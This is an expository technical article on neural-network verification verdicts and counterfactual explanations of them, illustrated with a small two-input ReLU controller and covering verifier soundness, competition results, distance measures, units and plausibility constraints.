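# Counterfactual explanations of neural-network verification results

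## What a neural-network verifier answers and what it leaves unexplained

Neural-network verification tries to prove mathematically that a trained network has a property its designers require on every input in some set, including untested ones. A verifier is a program that attempts such proofs. Its answer, called the verdict, is often only that the property holds or fails. A counterfactual explanation adds the smallest change that would have reversed the verdict, either to one input or to the set of inputs the property covers. How much this adds depends on how much information the verdict already contains.

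### Networks and controllers

Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, treats a neural network as a graph that turns one list of real numbers into another. Each node computes one number from the numbers on its incoming edges. In a feed-forward network, the edges run only from the input layer through one or more hidden layers to the output. A hidden unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and applies an activation function to the result. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, the input space of a network of ReLU units splits into linear regions, and the network computes one linear formula on each region.

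A controller is a network that maps a measured state to an action (called a policy in reinforcement learning). Such networks can be small. *Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) lists thirteen that researchers had proposed for computer systems, most with fewer than 400 neurons. One of them, the Internet congestion controller Aurora, has 48. The controllers' inputs are a few quantities that experts picked by hand, which makes it possible to write meaningful requirements.

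The controller used for illustration from here on is smaller still. It takes two measurements, x1 and x2, and computes

N(x1, x2) = 2 ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) − 4.

A negative output means "slow down" and a positive one "speed up". At (1, 1) the output is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so the controller slows down.

The network's decision boundary, the set of inputs where the output is zero, has three straight parts. Where x2 is zero or less, the second ReLU contributes nothing and the boundary is the vertical line x1 = 2. Where both measurements are positive, it is the line 2 x1 + x2 = 4, from (2, 0) to (0, 4). Where x1 is zero or less, it is the horizontal line x2 = 4. The network classifies every input below and to the left of this boundary as "slow down".

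### The verification problem and its three verdicts

A property has a precondition P, which picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition Q, which the output must satisfy. The verification problem is to prove that

for all x, P(x) implies Q(N(x)),

or else to find an x that breaks the claim. Any input that satisfies P and whose output violates Q is a counterexample, wherever in the region it lies.

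Albarghouthi gives an example from a collision-avoidance network for aircraft, which scores each manoeuvre and picks the one with the lowest score. The score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 when the other aircraft is at least 55,947 feet away and slow (velocity at most 60) and the network's own aircraft is fast (velocity at least 1,145). The network should not penalise doing nothing too heavily when a slow aircraft is far away.

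"Proven" means that no counterexample exists, "falsified" means that the verifier has found one, and "unknown" means that it stopped without settling the matter. Many tools instead print SAT or UNSAT, which are easy to read backwards. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023) explain in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* that the convention is to search for an input that satisfies P while its output violates Q. SAT means that such an input exists, so the property is false, and UNSAT means that none exists, so the property is true.

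How much a verdict can be trusted depends on the verifier's soundness and completeness. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines a verifier as sound if the property holds whenever the verifier returns "holds", and as complete if it never returns "unknown" and every "violated" it returns is correct. A complete verifier always returns "holds" or "violated" eventually, but in practice its user may stop it first.

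A small example shows where "unknown" comes from. Suppose the property to prove is that a network computing ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − 0.5 has a negative output for every x between 0 and 1. The property holds because the output is always −0.5. But a verifier that tracks only the range of each unit treats the two ReLU terms as independent values between 0 and 1, so its upper bound for the output is 1 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. That bound is correct, so the method is sound, but it is too loose to prove the property. Searching for counterexamples at random or with an adversarial attack (an optimiser that looks for inputs with bad outputs) can disprove a property, but failing to find a counterexample does not prove that the property holds.

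Complete methods avoid both problems by splitting the region into cases, but their worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a set of 60,000 robustness questions about image classifiers. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the competition, ran out of time on 2,994 of them, even with 1,000 seconds for each.

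The competition's totals also show that proving a property is harder than falsifying it, since a proof must cover every input in the specified region and a counterexample is a single input. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry, ran an adversarial attack, then tried an incomplete proof method, and stopped if neither succeeded. In the main track it found 1,007 counterexamples to the winner's 1,182, but completed only 544 proofs to the winner's 1,982.

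An outsider can check a "falsified" verdict by running the network on the counterexample and looking at the output. A "proven" verdict usually comes with nothing comparable to run, and Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs only as a longer-term goal for the competition. A "proven" verdict still has value, but it can be wrong, because a method that is sound on paper can have bugs in its code. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou had a reported success rate of 100% on a set of vision networks, but its proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for more such cases by training 26 networks to misclassify 206 chosen inputs while resisting attack everywhere else, so that the usual preliminary search would miss the planted counterexamples and the verifier would have to attempt a proof.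 Marabou, NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN all returned "proven" for properties that were false by construction.

A "falsified" result can be ambiguous near the boundary because verifiers usually reason about exact real numbers, while computers round. At (4/3, 4/3) the small controller's exact output is 0, but a computer cannot store 4/3 exactly. The nearest double-precision number is slightly too small, so the exact output there is slightly negative, yet ordinary double-precision arithmetic returns 0. Whether that input breaks the property "the output is negative" therefore depends on whether one uses the exact or the rounded calculation. The competition's organisers put counterexamples that pass only within a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category, and they concede that the classification of extreme borderline cases can still depend on numerical details.

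### One call and many

The most studied property of a single network call is local robustness. P covers every input within a distance ε of a fixed input, and Q requires the same decision for all of them. Distance is usually the largest change in any one coordinate, so with two inputs the region is a square. For the small controller, the property around (1, 1) with ε = 0.1 is that the output is negative for all x1 and x2 between 0.9 and 1.1. The output never falls when a measurement rises, so it is largest at the corner (1.1, 1.1). Its value there is −0.7, which proves the property.

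Controllers run repeatedly, though, and each action affects the next state. Yang, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework*, informally describe safety as the controller never taking an undesired action, and liveness as it eventually taking a desired one. For a congestion controller, a safety property might require it to cut its sending rate whenever packet loss is very high, and a liveness property might require it to eventually raise the rate if network conditions stay excellent.

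To state safety and liveness properties exactly, Eliyahu and colleagues need, besides the network, a set of initial states, a transition relation that defines which states can follow each state, and the set of bad states (for safety) or good states (for liveness). A safety violation is a finite run from an initial state to a bad one. A liveness violation is a run that returns to a state it has already visited without passing through a good state, since the system could repeat that loop forever.

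Suppose the small controller starts at (1, 1), and both measurements rise by 1/4 after every "slow down" and fall by 1/4 after every "speed up". The first output is −1, so the controller slows down and the state moves to (1.25, 1.25). The output there is −0.25, so the controller slows down again and the state moves to (1.5, 1.5). There the output is 0.5 and the controller speeds up. After that, the state alternates between these last two points. The liveness property "the controller eventually speeds up" therefore holds.

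Suppose the controller must never speed up while x1 is zero or less. This requirement fails as a property of a single call over all inputs, because the output at (0, 5) is 1. The running system still satisfies it as a safety property, because no run from (1, 1) gets near (0, 5), so the genuine counterexample to the single-call property has no bearing on the safety property.

The transition relation can also mislead by being too permissive. Real environments are hard to describe exactly, so Eliyahu and colleagues allow a relation that includes every transition that can happen and perhaps some that cannot. A property proved with such a relation still holds for the real system, but a counterexample may depend on a transition that cannot happen. If the engineer writes only that the measurements rise by between 0 and 1/2 after a "slow down", the state may stay at (1, 1) forever, and a verifier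 will report a loop in which the controller never speeds up, even though the real system has no such loop.

The tool whiRL checks runs of a fixed length k by placing k copies of the network side by side and giving them to an ordinary verifier as one large network. With n neurons per copy, the worst-case running time grows from about 2 to the power n to about 2 to the power kn. The method can also miss a violation that takes more than k steps, so finding no violation at k = 3 does not rule one out in longer runs.

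### What the bare verdict omits

In the local robustness example at (1, 1), the verdict is "proven" for ε = 0.1. It is also "proven" for ε = 0.3, where the output at the worst corner, (1.3, 1.3), is −0.1. At ε = 0.4 the worst corner gives 0.2, and the verdict becomes "falsified". Someone who sees only the first two verdicts cannot tell that the second property is much closer to failing. Similarly, for the aircraft property, a proof that a score stays below 1,500 does not show whether its true maximum is 1,499 or 200. This margin is probably what matters most to an engineer who expects the sensors to drift or plans to retrain the network next month.

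A verifier returns a counterexample with a "falsified" verdict, but it is whichever one the search happened to reach. For example, the small controller does not slow down for all x1 and x2 between −5 and 5. Counterexamples include (5, 5), with output 11; (5, −5), with output 6; and (1.6, 1), with output 0.2. The third differs from (1, 1) by 0.6 in a single measurement, but all three are equally valid answers to the verification problem.

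If anything, common search methods favour counterexamples far from a particular state. Many verifiers begin with attacks that look for the worst output anywhere in the region, with no reward for staying close to that state. SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, is based on the premise that violations are most likely near the extremes of the network's output. On the small controller, a search that starts at (1, 1) and keeps making the output worse ends at the corner (5, 5), unless it stops at the first violation it finds.

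How much this matters depends on how the counterexample is used. Eliyahu and colleagues suggest three uses: as a sign that the network needs more training, as an extra training example, and as a guide to when a hand-written rule should override the network. Any counterexample will do for the first use. That is less certain for the second, and Yang and colleagues say existing training loops are slow partly because they rely on a single counterexample from each computationally intensive round of verification. The third use depends on where the counterexample is. If an engineer learns only of (5, 5) and writes an override for the states around it, the controller can still speed up at (1.6, 1).

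## What counts as a counterfactual explanation of a verdict

The most useful counterexample for an engineer who has to write an override would be the input closest to (1, 1) at which the small controller stops slowing down. That input is one kind of counterfactual explanation. Two other kinds apply to whole regions: the smallest enlargement of the region that makes a proven property fail, and the smallest shrinkage that makes a failing property hold.

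### Three definitions

Each definition needs a measure of distance, d(x, y), which is the largest change in any one measurement, as in the robustness example. An output of exactly zero counts as a failure to slow down.

Take an input x0 at which the controller slows down. Its nearest counterfactual input is the x that solves

minimise d(x0, x) subject to N(x) ≥ 0,

and the minimum is the robustness radius of x0. Within distance r of (1, 1), the output is largest at the corner (1 + r, 1 + r), where it equals 3(1 + r) − 4. That reaches zero at r = 1/3, so the nearest counterfactual input is (4/3, 4/3).

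For the smallest enlargement, start from a region R on which the output is provably negative everywhere, and let R + t be the region after every side has moved outwards by t. The smallest enlargement is

the least t ≥ 0 for which some x in R + t has N(x) ≥ 0.

The squares around (1, 1) with ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.3 both get the verdict "proven", but the smallest enlargement is 7/30 (about 0.23) for ε = 0.1 and 1/30 (about 0.03) for ε = 0.3.

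For the smallest shrinkage, start from a region R on which the property fails, and let R − t be the region after every side has moved inwards by t. The smallest shrinkage is

the greatest lower bound of the t for which every x in R − t has N(x) < 0.

For the square with ε = 0.4, this distance is 0.4 − 1/3 = 1/15, or about 0.067. Moving the sides in by 0.06 leaves a corner at (1.34, 1.34), where the output is still 0.02. Moving them in by 0.07 leaves a corner at (1.33, 1.33), where the output is −0.01.

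The smallest enlargement depends on the counterexample closest to the region from outside, so it equals the smallest robustness radius of any input in the region. To find the smallest shrinkage, we need the counterexample deepest inside the region. For ε = 0.4, this is (4/3, 4/3), which is 1/15 from the nearest side. A verifier may well return (1.4, 1.4) instead, but that point is on the edge, so almost no shrinkage is needed to exclude it.

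Any of these quantities may fail to exist. The network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) − 0.5 outputs −0.5 everywhere, so no input reverses its answer and the property holds however much the region is enlarged. Conversely, shrinking a square centred on (2, 2) cannot make the property hold, because the output at the centre is 2.

An engineer can also repair a failing property without changing the region. Yang and colleagues call one property a relaxation of another if the original implies it, and they relax properties by shrinking the precondition or widening the postcondition. With ε = 0.4, for instance, the requirement "the output is at most 0.2" holds on the whole square. Their "gap" is the distance, in one chosen parameter, between the property the engineer wanted and the closest relaxation at which the verdict changes. If a network should output more than 0 but a verifier can prove only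 "more than −5", the gap is 5. They allow only one parameter because the search takes a lot of computation.

Yang and colleagues' formula for counterfactual inputs seems to need a correction. As printed, the property is that every input in a box around x0 has the target output. This is false for a box of any size, because x0 is in the box and has a different output, so the verdict never changes. The search works if the property is instead that no input in the box has the target output. With that change, it also covers runs of several steps, where they set a separate limit on how much each state may change.

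### One input or a whole region

One counterexample is enough to falsify a property, but proving it requires an argument about the whole region. Both are needed to show that a change to the region is the smallest, as the definitions require. For ε = 0.3, showing that 1/30 is the smallest enlargement takes the input (4/3, 4/3), which breaks the property on the enlarged square, and a proof that the property holds for every smaller enlargement. For a shrinkage, the proof shows that the property holds on the reduced region, and the input shows that it fails on a slightly larger one.

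This matters when no proof is available. Someone with only an attack program can still find (1.35, 1.35), where the output is 0.05, and so learn that the robustness radius of (1, 1) is at most 0.35. That is a correct answer, though not the best one. The same input lies 0.05 inside the square with ε = 0.4, so it also shows that a shrinkage of 0.05 or less is too small. But the engineer still has no region on which the controller is known to slow down, and finding more inputs like this one wouldn't provide one.

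A property that holds on a square also holds on every square inside it, because enlarging a region can add counterexamples but never remove any. A proof for ε = 0.33 and the single counterexample (1.34, 1.34) therefore show that the radius is between 0.33 and 0.34.

Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations*, use this link between inputs and regions. They first express the search for the nearest counterfactual as a minimisation problem, then as a yes-or-no query: is there an input within distance δ of x0 with the other decision? A verifier can answer that query, and repeating it for different values of δ finds the minimum distance to any desired precision.

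### Distances without a nearest point

The definitions above count an output of zero as reversed. Suppose instead that the controller must speed up, so the condition is N(x) > 0. The input (4/3, 4/3) no longer qualifies. The input (1.34, 1.34) does, with output 0.02, but (1.334, 1.334) also qualifies, with output 0.002, and is closer to (1, 1).

The sequence never ends, because no input with a positive output is the nearest one to (1, 1). The output changes continuously, so from any such input, a small enough step towards (1, 1) keeps the output positive and shortens the distance. The distances have a greatest lower bound of 1/3, but no input with a positive output attains it.

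A nearest counterfactual can exist in one direction and not the other. Mohammadi and colleagues define a favourable decision, such as a loan, by h(x) ≥ 0 and a refusal by h(x) < 0. If h is continuous and there are no other restrictions, a refused applicant has a nearest approved neighbour whenever any approved input exists. For an approved applicant, the distance to the set of refused inputs is defined, but no refused input is nearest.

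The same applies to regions. If the property is "the output is negative", the square around (1, 1) fails at exactly ε = 1/3, so a smallest enlargement exists, but a shrinkage has to go slightly below 1/3. If the property is "the output is zero or negative", a smallest shrinkage exists, but an enlargement has to go slightly above 1/3. Requiring a small margin can avoid this problem. For example, if the output must be at least 0.03, the small controller again has a nearest counterfactual input, though it is 0.01 farther away.

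### From possible worlds to program runs

The idea of explaining something by the smallest change that would have undone it comes from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1973 analysed causes in terms of possible worlds, or ways things could have been. On his account, as summarised in *Error Explanation with Distance Metrics* (Groce, 2004), an effect depends on a cause if the effect is missing in all the most similar worlds that lack the cause. To decide whether Larry slipped because Curly dropped a banana peel, we imagine a world without Curly's peel but otherwise as much like ours as possible, which rules out adding a peel dropped by Moe.

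The similarity of two worlds is hard to judge, and philosophers have criticised Lewis's criteria. Groce avoided the difficulty by comparing runs of a computer program instead of worlds. He started with a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible runs for one that violates a specification. When it finds a failing run, the programmer still has to work out what went wrong. Groce's tool, explain, looks for the passing run closest to the failing one and reports the differences.

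The distance between two runs is the number of variables whose values differ. The size of each difference is ignored, so a change from 5 to 6 counts as much as a change from 5 to a million. Runs can be compared this way because the model checker, CBMC, unrolls every loop up to a fixed limit and gives each assignment in the program its own variable, which makes every run within the limit a list of values for the same variables.

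Groce, Chaki and colleagues (2006), in a longer article of the same title, illustrate this with a program that should store the smallest of three inputs in "least" and the largest in "most". One faulty line stores a new minimum in "most". On the inputs 1, 0, 1 the program ends with least = 1 and most = 0, which violates the requirement that least not exceed most. The closest passing run has the inputs 1, 1, 1. It differs from the failing run in five values, including the condition that guards the faulty line, so the explanation leads the programmer to that line. One of the five values belongs to an assignment that neither run executes, which Groce and colleagues acknowledge is odd.

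Groce also proved that the reported differences are a cause in Lewis's sense. Let D be the set of variables on which the failing run and the passing run differ. Suppose another run takes the passing run's values on all of D and still fails. It must differ from the passing run on some variable outside D, where the two original runs agree. So it differs from the failing run on all of D and at least one more variable, which makes it farther from the failing run than the passing run is. The failure therefore depends on D. Groce notes in a footnote that the proof works for any passing run, so the link to causation does not require the closest one. Choosing the closest one keeps the list of differences short.

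Groce's main experiment used a 173-line component of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, in 41 faulty versions. The available specification exposed the fault in five of them. He scored each report by the share of the program that a reader could skip when searching outwards from the reported lines, assuming the reader recognises a faulty line on sight. The raw failing runs scored 0.35 to 0.51, while the final explanations scored 0.88 to 0.93 and each took under ten seconds.

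Four of the five versions needed an added assumption to produce a useful explanation, though. In one, a programmer had changed a "greater than or equal" to a "greater than", and the specification was of the form "if A, then not B". The closest passing run made A false, which satisfied the specification but did not help locate the fault. After Groce added the assumption that A stays true, the first computed value in the explanation came from the faulty line. One of the four needed a second assumption because the closest passing run had switched the collision-avoidance system off. Without the assumptions, a step meant to remove irrelevant differences also removed the fault from the explanation, and all four scored 0.00. Five versions of one small program are thin evidence, and a score for an ideal reader does not show that real programmers find faults faster.

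The same problem arises for networks. Take the property "the output is negative whenever both measurements lie between 0 and 1.8", which fails at (1.8, 1.8). The input (1.81, 1.8) is only 0.01 away, but it satisfies the property only because 1.81 is outside the range. The nearest input at which the controller slows down is about 0.47 away. This is a good reason to define a counterfactual input by the network's output, as above, rather than by whether the input satisfies the whole property.

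### Decisions about people

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, brought counterfactual explanations to machine-learning decisions about people. In their example, a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000, who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They define a counterfactual explanation as a statement that the system returned a score because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other, stated values and everything else had stayed the same.

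That definition does not require the closest alternative. They write that an explanation should ideally change the values as little as possible, but they often prefer several different explanations, since the applicant may be unable to make the smallest change. They search with an ordinary training optimiser from several random starting points, and weight the change in each variable by how much that variable varies in the data. The search may find a very close alternative but does not prove that nothing is closer, which a verifier can do.

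Their notion is also more modest than Lewis's. If someone believes a person is honest because they are a Capricorn, a different star sign would have changed that belief, whether or not star signs have anything to do with honesty. Similarly, a counterfactual for a congestion controller describes how the controller responds to its measurements, not what causes congestion.

One such explanation also shows only part of that response. Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that changes an applicant's race shows that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant. The small controller stops slowing down if x1 rises from 1 to 1.5 and x2 stays at 1. But x2 also has an effect, because at x1 = 1.4 the controller slows down when x2 is 1 and speeds up when x2 is 1.4.

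### Four related notions

Suppose the small controller's sensors can report only values between 0 and 1.8, and the current state is (1, 1). The nearest counterfactual input is still (4/3, 4/3).

Both (1.8, 1.8) and (4/3, 4/3) are counterexamples to "the controller always slows down", but only (4/3, 4/3) is also the nearest counterfactual input.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network go wrong. Finding one can be exactly the same optimisation. Wachter and colleagues say of DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters an image's class, that it computes "a counterfactual by a different name". The purpose is different. If the true state is (1, 1) and an attacker shifts the readings to (4/3, 4/3), the controller should still slow down, and its failure to do so is an error. If the state really has moved to (4/3, 4/3), the new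 output may be quite right, and the counterfactual marks where the controller's decision changes. (Whether adversarial examples explain anything is a matter of dispute.)

Attacks and explanations call for different side conditions. According to Wachter and colleagues, most attacks make small changes to many variables, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. An explanation should preferably change few variables and describe something that could happen. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore restrict the search to plausible inputs and to changes a person could make, which excludes lowering a person's age.

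Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, define a sufficient-feature explanation as a set of features whose current values guarantee the same class, whatever values the other features take. For the small controller, x1 = 1 is sufficient because the output is −0.2 even with x2 at 1.8. Every counterfactual input in the range must therefore change x1. The value x2 = 1 is not sufficient, because x1 = 1.8 then gives 0.6. Kolárik and colleagues also allow a range in place of a fixed value, and here any x1 from 0 to 1.09 guarantees slowing down.

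There is also a local version, which covers only inputs within a distance ε of the current one. When ε is below 1/3, the small controller slows down for all values of the two measurements within that distance, so the engineer need not hold either one fixed. The robustness radius is therefore the distance at which the empty set of features stops being sufficient.

Finally, a counterfactual can change the network instead of the input. Goldberger, Adi and colleagues (2020), in *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification*, look for the smallest change to the weights that gives the required outputs on a fixed set of inputs. They change only one layer, because unknown weights in successive layers would multiply each other. This restriction turns the task into an ordinary verification query with the weight changes as its inputs.

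The small controller's output layer has weights 2 and 1 and a constant of −4. If the constant stays fixed, the smallest change that raises the output at (1, 1) to zero adds 0.5 to each weight. Goldberger and colleagues argue that a minimal change is less likely than retraining to disturb a network's other behaviour. That is plausible, but the guarantee covers only the inputs on the list. At (1.2, 1), the original controller outputs −0.6 and slows down, while the modified one outputs 0.5 and speeds up.

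## How distance is measured and how it changes the answer

So far, the distance between two inputs has been the largest change in any one measurement. By that definition, (4/3, 4/3) is the nearest counterfactual input to (1, 1). The same controller has a different nearest counterfactual under another definition of distance, or under the same definition with the measurements in different units.

### Four measures of distance

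Suppose x1 changes by d1 and x2 by d2. Four measures are in common use:

- L1, the sum of the changes, |d1| + |d2|
- L2, the straight-line or Euclidean distance, √(d1² + d2²)
- L∞ (L-infinity), the larger of |d1| and |d2|, which is the measure used so far
- L0, or Hamming distance, the number of measurements that change at all

The small controller's output is −1 at (1, 1), and it rises by 2 for each unit of x1 and by 1 for each unit of x2. So while both measurements stay positive, changing x1 by d1 and x2 by d2 reverses the decision exactly when 2 d1 + d2 ≥ 1.

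Under L1, the nearest counterfactual changes only x1, to (1.5, 1), at distance 0.5, because a change in x1 raises the output twice as much as an equal change in x2. Under L2, the shortest path to a straight boundary is perpendicular to it, which here means moving x1 twice as far as x2, to (1.4, 1.2), at a distance of about 0.447. Under L∞, x2 can move as far as x1 without increasing the distance, so both move equally, to (4/3, 4/3), at distance 1/3.

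Under L0, (1.5, 1), (1, 2) and (1000, 1) are all at distance 1, because L0 ignores the size of a change, as does Groce's distance between program runs.

The same reasoning gives a formula for any linear region. If the output is g short of zero and has slopes w1, ..., wn in the n inputs, the distance to the boundary is

L1: g / max |wi|

L2: g / √(w1² + ... + wn²)

L∞: g / (|w1| + ... + |wn|)

provided the nearest point it implies lies inside the region. With g = 1 and slopes of 2 and 1, these are 1/2, 1/√5 and 1/3. With thirty inputs of equal slope, the L1 distance would be thirty times the L∞ distance, so a robustness radius of 0.1 means little to someone who doesn't know the measure.

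The right measure depends on what the engineer expects to go wrong. If every sensor may drift by up to some tolerance at the same time, L∞ is the natural choice, because the region within that distance contains exactly the readings that the drift can produce. If the sensors have independent, normally distributed errors with equal variance, the nearest counterfactual under L2 is also the most likely one. L1 and L0 suit a fault in one or two sensors. They also suit a human reader, who will find a change to one feature easier to understand than small changes to all of them.

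Wachter and colleagues recommend L1 partly for this reason, but an approximate search can lose the benefit. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) ran Wachter and colleagues' method on ReLU networks with 7 to 60 inputs, trained on 21 datasets. The resulting counterfactuals changed about 20 features on average. On the same cases, a solver-based method that returns a set from which no feature can be removed needed about two. This is probably because a gradient-based optimiser shrinks the unneeded changes without bringing them to exactly zero, and L0 counts a feature as changed even if it moves by only 0.0001.

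L0 leaves many ties. Ignatiev and colleagues tried to list every nearest counterfactual under L0 for models that combine many decision trees, where each feature's range splits into finitely many intervals. In the 3,327 cases that finished within five minutes, the median number of nearest counterfactuals was 19 and the largest was 17,697. Another 428 cases ran out of time. In practice, L0 therefore needs a second measure to break the ties. On the small controller, minimizing the number of changed features first and the size of the change second gives (1.5, 1).

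Some published "proximity" terms are not distances. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) uses one minus a weighted cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two inputs from the origin. If both measurements run from 0 to 5, (4/3, 4/3) and (5, 5) are both at "distance" zero from (1, 1), so the term does not favor the smaller change.

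### Units and weights

Suppose an engineer starts to record x2 in a unit ten times as large, so that a reading of 1 becomes 0.1. After a matching change to the network's weights, the controller makes exactly the same decisions. The nearest counterfactuals still move, because a change in x2 now counts for a tenth of what it did. Converted back to the original units, they are:

| Measure | Nearest to (1, 1) in the original units | Nearest to (1, 1) after the change of unit |
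|---|---|---|
| L1 | (1.5, 1) | (1, 2) |
| L2 | (1.4, 1.2) | (1.02, 1.96) |
| L∞ | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.08, 1.83) |

Under L1, the explanation has switched entirely from x1 to x2, as it would for any unit more than twice the original size. L0 is the only one of the four measures that does not depend on units.

Wachter and colleagues show that an unscaled distance can give an impossible answer. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then asked what would bring each prediction to the average. For a student with a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48, the unscaled L2 distance gave a grade average of −1.6 and an exam score of 45.9. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so a change that is enormous for a grade average is still a short distance. Scaling by the standard deviation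 gave 3.5 and 33.1. Their preferred weighting of L1 gave 3.7 and 32.4, leaving the grade average unchanged.

(Their printed formula for the scaled L2 distance divides each squared difference by the standard deviation, so it still depends on the units. Dividing by the square of the standard deviation would remove the dependence.)

The usual remedies divide each change by a measure of how much the feature varies in the data. This measure may be the range, the standard deviation or, as Wachter and colleagues prefer, the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the recorded values from their own median.

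The choice of divisor matters when the data contain an outlier. Suppose the recorded values of x1 are 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and those of x2 are 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 6.2, where the last is a glitch. The L1 distances from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1) and to (1, 2) are 0.63 and 0.19 after division by the range, and 1.77 and 0.48 after division by the standard deviation. Both put (1, 2) nearer, because the glitch inflates the range and standard deviation of x2. After division by the MAD, the distances are 2.5 and 10, so (1.5, 1) is nearer. If the last reading had been 1.2, (1.5, 1) would have been nearer under all three.

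The MAD fails in a different way. It is zero if more than half of the recorded values are identical, which makes the weighted distance undefined. This would happen with a packet-loss measurement that is usually zero.

An engineer who knows the equipment can set the weights without data. Suppose the sensor for x1 is accurate to 0.1 and the sensor for x2 to 0.5. Dividing each change by the sensor's accuracy and using L∞ gives (1.14, 1.71) as the nearest counterfactual, at a distance of 1.43. This means that, starting from true values of (1, 1), the controller keeps slowing down as long as each sensor's error stays below 1.43 times its rated accuracy. I expect such weights to be easier to defend than data-based ones.

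### Inputs with a history

Many controllers take past measurements as well as the current one. Aurora, for example, takes the last ten values of three quantities, or thirty numbers. Yang and colleagues search for the smallest change to these inputs that reverses a verdict on Aurora. They describe the change with only three half-widths, a, b and c, one for each quantity, and report √(a² + b² + c²) as the Euclidean distance. They seem to apply each half-width at all ten time steps, though they do not say so explicitly.

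If so, the measure takes the largest deviation over time for each feature and then combines the features by L2. That differs from the Euclidean distance between the full inputs, as a history of two features, u and v, over three time steps shows:

| Change to the history | Deviations of u | Deviations of v | Length of the half-widths | Full Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief change in both | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
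| Lasting change in both | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Larger brief change in u | 0.6, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lasting change is nearer than the larger brief one when measured by the half-widths but farther when measured by the full Euclidean distance, so the nearest counterfactual can depend on which measure is used. With k time steps, the full distance is between 1 and √k times the length of the half-width vector, so for ten steps it can be up to about 3.2 times that length.

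Using the half-widths is reasonable because when a network link slows down, the delay stays higher at every later step, and they count that as one change rather than ten. But they also count a glitch at a single step as much as a lasting shift of the same size. Once one step has moved, the others can move as far without adding to the distance, so the nearest counterfactual will tend to move them all, for the same reason that L∞ moves both measurements of the small controller. The distances for Aurora are therefore not comparable with Euclidean robustness radii for other networks.

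### Keeping the answer possible

A nearest counterfactual is little use if the state it describes cannot occur. The simplest safeguard is to restrict each feature to its valid range, which can matter more than the choice of distance measure. If x1 can never exceed 1.3, L1, L2 and L∞ all give (1.3, 1.4) as the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1), at distances of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4.

Aurora has a limit of this kind. Its send ratio input compares packets sent with packets received, and Yang and colleagues point out that a value below 1 would mean more packets arrived than were sent. Some regions in their counterfactual searches nevertheless extend below 1.

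Range limits are not enough for a feature that takes only certain values. In the law-school data, race was coded as 0 or 1, and the unrestricted search returned values such as −0.3 and 0.9. Limiting race to values between 0 and 1 would still have allowed 0.9. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with race fixed at 1, and kept the nearer result.

The value of one feature can also limit the value of another. Suppose x1 is the lowest delay seen so far and x2 is the current delay, so x1 can never exceed x2. Then (1.5, 1) and (1.4, 1.2) are impossible, and (4/3, 4/3) is the nearest counterfactual under L1, L2 and L∞. When a property covers several steps and each input includes past readings, the inputs at successive steps are linked too. If a controller's input is its last three readings, and these are 1, 1 and 1.2, its next input must begin with 1 and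 1.2.

If the relationship between inputs is only approximate, the distance measure can account for it. The Mahalanobis distance is a version of L2 that counts a change as smaller if it follows the correlations in the data. *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists it among the measures in earlier work. If x1 and x2 each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the nearest counterfactual to (1, 1) is about (1.34, 1.32), and both inputs rise. If the correlation is −0.8, the nearest counterfactual is about (1.67, 0.67), and x2 falls as x1 rises.

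Wachter and colleagues deliberately leave out such links between features. Their explanations can help people find mistakes in their own records, where one entry can be wrong while the others are right. They also doubt that anyone could build an accurate model of how all the features affect each other and explain it to a lay audience. The first argument also applies to a controller with a faulty sensor, since one sensor can fail while the others keep working, but not to a real change in the network, which would shift several measurements at once.

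### Staying close to observed data

An input can be within every range and satisfy every known relationship between features, yet be unlike any input the controller has received. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) separates the distance to the boundary from the amount of data on the other side, because the nearest crossing may lead to a region with hardly any data.

*GradCFA* (2026) measures closeness to data by the average distance from the counterfactual to its k nearest observed cases. This is one term in what the search minimises, so a counterfactual can lie farther from the data if it does better on the other terms. *Manifold-Aligned Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks* (Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis, 2024) instead makes closeness to data a strict requirement, using the Local Outlier Factor. This factor compares how densely the data surround a point with how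 densely they surround its neighbours, and a value above 1 marks the point as an outlier.

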